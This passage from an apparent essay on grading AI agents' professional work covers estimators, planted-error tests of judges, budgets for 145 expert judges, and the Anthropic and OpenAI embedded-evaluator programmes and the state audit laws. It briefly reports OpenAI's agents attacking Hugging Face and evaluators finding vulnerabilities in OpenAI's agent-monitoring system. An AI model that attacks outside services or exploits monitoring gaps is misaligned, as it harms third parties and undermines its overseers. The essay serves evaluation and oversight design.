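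The panel sees only outputs with two grades. If its decisions replaced the first verdicts on a fifth of the sample, they would correct only about a fifth of any overall bias. The difference estimator, which corrects automated grades with a small expert sample, works here too. Suppose the first judges pass 70% of all outputs. On the random share with second grades, they pass 71%, but only 66% pass after the panel settles the disagreements. Subtracting this five-point difference from 70% gives a corrected success rate of 65%.

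*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde et al., 2026) proposes a stricter rule for academic peer review, under which a reviewer's judgment could influence the decision only after someone else had checked that it was clear and supported by evidence. Checking every verdict this way would be expensive, but it seems worthwhile for the few that could have serious consequences, such as a finding that an agent's medical advice was dangerous.

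### Planting errors to test the judges

Two judges may agree because both missed the same mistake. Evaluators can measure how often judges miss mistakes by giving them outputs with known errors. Airports similarly test screening staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

An expert takes a sound output and changes something that matters, such as a drug dose or a filing deadline. A second expert confirms that the change is a real error, and the evaluators mix the altered output in with the others. They also include some outputs that experts have thoroughly checked and confirmed to be sound, to measure how often judges fail good work.

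Let s be the share of faulty outputs that judges catch, f the share of sound outputs that they wrongly fail, and p the true share of outputs that are faulty. Then

share failed = ps + (1 − p)f

p = (share failed − f) / (s − f)

Suppose judges fail 20% of an agent's outputs. If they catch 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones, about 23% of the outputs are faulty. If they catch only 44% and wrongly fail 10%, as in the study of teaching videos, about 29% are faulty. Correcting for the judges' mistakes also magnifies random error, by a factor of about 1.5 in the first case and nearly 3 in the second.

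Planted errors may be easier to catch than an agent's own. A changed dose may contradict the rest of the document, whereas an agent that has misunderstood the case can produce a document that is wrong but consistent. Evaluators could also reuse real mistakes that experts found in earlier rounds, though this leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed. They must exclude all the test outputs from the agent's success rate.

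### Outputs that cross fields

An output that draws on several fields needs a small team. Each specialist judges one part and lists what it assumes about the others, and one person checks that the dates, units and assumptions match. The team then gives a single verdict on the whole output. The whole process could easily take four hours instead of one, so evaluators should treat these outputs as a separate stratum. Otherwise an unexpectedly large number of them could use up the budget.

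### What 2,400 hours would buy

Suppose evaluators have 2,400 expert hours to cover 20 fields, and each grade takes one hour. They can grade 2,000 outputs once and 400 of those a second time. They first assign 40 outputs to each field, which uses 800 outputs and gives each field a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points. They divide another 800 among the fields in proportion to each field's share of use. They take the last 400 outputs from medicine and structural engineering, where mistakes could injure people.

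| Fields | Share of use, each | Minimum | Extra for use | Extra for harm | Outputs per field | Margin per field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business operations | 30% | 40 | 240 | 0 | 280 | ±6 points |
| Four medium-sized fields | 10% | 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 | ±9 points |
| Medicine and structural engineering | 2% | 40 | 16 | 200 | 256 | ±6 points |
| Thirteen other small fields | 2% | 40 | 16 | 0 | 56 | ±13 points |

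The overall success rate, weighted by use, has a margin of error of about ±2.7 percentage points. Dividing all 2,000 outputs among fields in proportion to use would reduce this to ±2.2, but the estimates for medicine and structural engineering would be much less precise.

The second grades are also worth the time. Spending those 400 hours on new outputs instead would reduce the overall margin only from ±2.7 to about ±2.5 points. Second grades let evaluators estimate how often experts agree, with a margin of about ±4 points if the true rate is around 80%. Estimates for single fields would be much less precise, since 20 pairs of grades per field would give a margin of about ±18 points.

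These margins assume that the verdicts are independent. If each judge is the first to grade 14 outputs, and verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the overall margin grows to about ±3.4 points and the margin in the smallest fields to about ±17. This arrangement requires about 145 judges, who would each work for about 17 hours.

The 2,400 hours cover only grading ordinary outputs. If experts disagree on a quarter of the 400 outputs with second grades, a panel of three that spends half an hour on each would need 150 hours. Grading 200 outputs with planted errors and 100 sound ones takes another 300 hours. If one of the small fields consists of outputs that cross fields, its 56 outputs add 168 hours, because each takes four hours instead of one. The total is then about 3,000 hours, not counting the time needed to write criteria and plant errors.

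With this budget, evaluators could tell whether an agent succeeds at 60% or 70% of its work and find fields where it does much worse than average. If they repeated the evaluation with a new model, they could detect a change of about five percentage points in the overall success rate.

The experts' ratings couldn't reliably rank the 13 small fields. If experts found no dangerous errors in 256 medical outputs, the true rate could still be above 1%, and higher still if they missed some. A higher pass rate in law than in medicine could also mean the lawyers were more lenient. Because the sample comes from what people already ask agents to do, it can't show how well agents would do work that nobody gives them yet.

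### Finding and paying 145 judges

At the median wages GDPval used, about $47 an hour, 2,400 hours would cost about $114,000. Experienced specialists often charge more, and at $150 an hour the cost would be $360,000.

Finding the judges may be harder than paying them. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants for GDPval, and at that rate 145 judges would require more than 1,450 applicants. Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on peer review that better incentives can attract more reviewers but can't create scarce expertise on demand.

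Organisers should check applicants' licences and work history, but a licence doesn't show that someone still does this kind of work or checks it carefully. They could also ask applicants to grade a few outputs with planted errors. Five outputs would be too few to rank applicants, but enough to reject someone who misses every error. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the output, which rewards evaluators for rushing.

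Judges may also ask a chatbot for its opinion. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowdworkers did subjective labelling tasks with or without an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident and moved their answers closer to the model's. When researchers tested the model against those answers, its score was artificially high.

Specialists also turn to AI when there is too much to read. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack and acknowledged in their report that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing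 important details.

Having a second judge grade the same output wouldn't reveal that judges are copying a model's verdicts, and might hide it, because two judges who consult the same model will tend to agree. A ban on using AI would be hard to enforce. Evaluators could instead have judges submit a verdict before they use AI, then record any changes and the tools they used. They could also plant some errors that leading models usually miss, to help identify judges who copy a model's verdict.

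### Who should run the evaluation

The organisation in charge needs access to the outputs and enough independence to publish bad results. It also has to keep some information from the judges, such as which company's merger a memo describes, and some from the developer, such as which errors evaluators have planted. There are already ways to keep test material from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a test whose prompts Google can't see. Protecting customers' confidentiality is harder because 145 people have to read their documents.

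A central institute, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), doesn't depend on AI companies for money and can handle confidential material. But it may still depend on them for access. AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked. An institute would also have to bring in tax lawyers and structural engineers from outside, since few of them would want a permanent job testing AI.

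Professional bodies, such as medical colleges and bar associations, know who is qualified and can discipline members who leak a client's documents. But they have no access to the outputs, and their members could lose work to AI and so have a reason to grade harshly. Many fields, including most business operations, have no body that licenses everyone who does the work.

Commercial marketplaces can probably supply experts in more fields than anyone else. JobBench found its experts through two, Prolific and Upwork. But if the developer is the customer, a marketplace has a reason to please the developer. A similar concern applies to the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group.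 A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with them.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices, have the best access. For example, one employee of the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But these teams are small and specialise in AI safety. The arrangement at Anthropic also excludes customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. So METR's staff there can't read the memos and spreadsheets that customers receive, which a sample of real use would contain.

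Their independence is also in dispute. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and is too close to the company socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still has those social ties and still relies on companies for access.

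A combination would work better than any one of these. An embedded team could check that the log is complete and draw the sample, with permission from the customers whose work it contains. Where professional bodies exist, they could nominate judges, and marketplaces could supply the rest. A central institute could hold the money, plant the errors and publish the results. Developers could pay into a shared fund, as long as they had no say in who judged their agents.

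### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In the passage SE Gyges quotes, the evaluators' role is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training are safe. The passage names METR as an example of a suitable evaluator but sets no requirements for expertise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

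Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in assessing the capabilities of advanced models, including how such assessments can go wrong, and bars them from owning shares in the company. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings. Other evaluators have less access. One of them, the nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That review is the closest either company's programme comes to matching work with a specialist in its field.

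On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's team was due to start a six-week pilot in early December. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

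This falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which was the first task in Amodei's pledge.

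### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In late November it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* reported. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

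The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the results. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the law. However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report.

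California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors. According to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The people on an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise the subject requires. A team can therefore qualify even if no member has every skill needed, as with a panel of specialists. The law doesn't give auditors a right of access, but their reports must disclose any significant gaps in the evidence or access they had.

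Illinois's audits examine whether developers comply with its safety law, and California's rules apply to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law requires anyone to check the quality of an agent's tax memos or bridge calculations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party auditing. In November, one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The bill had not passed by the end of that month.
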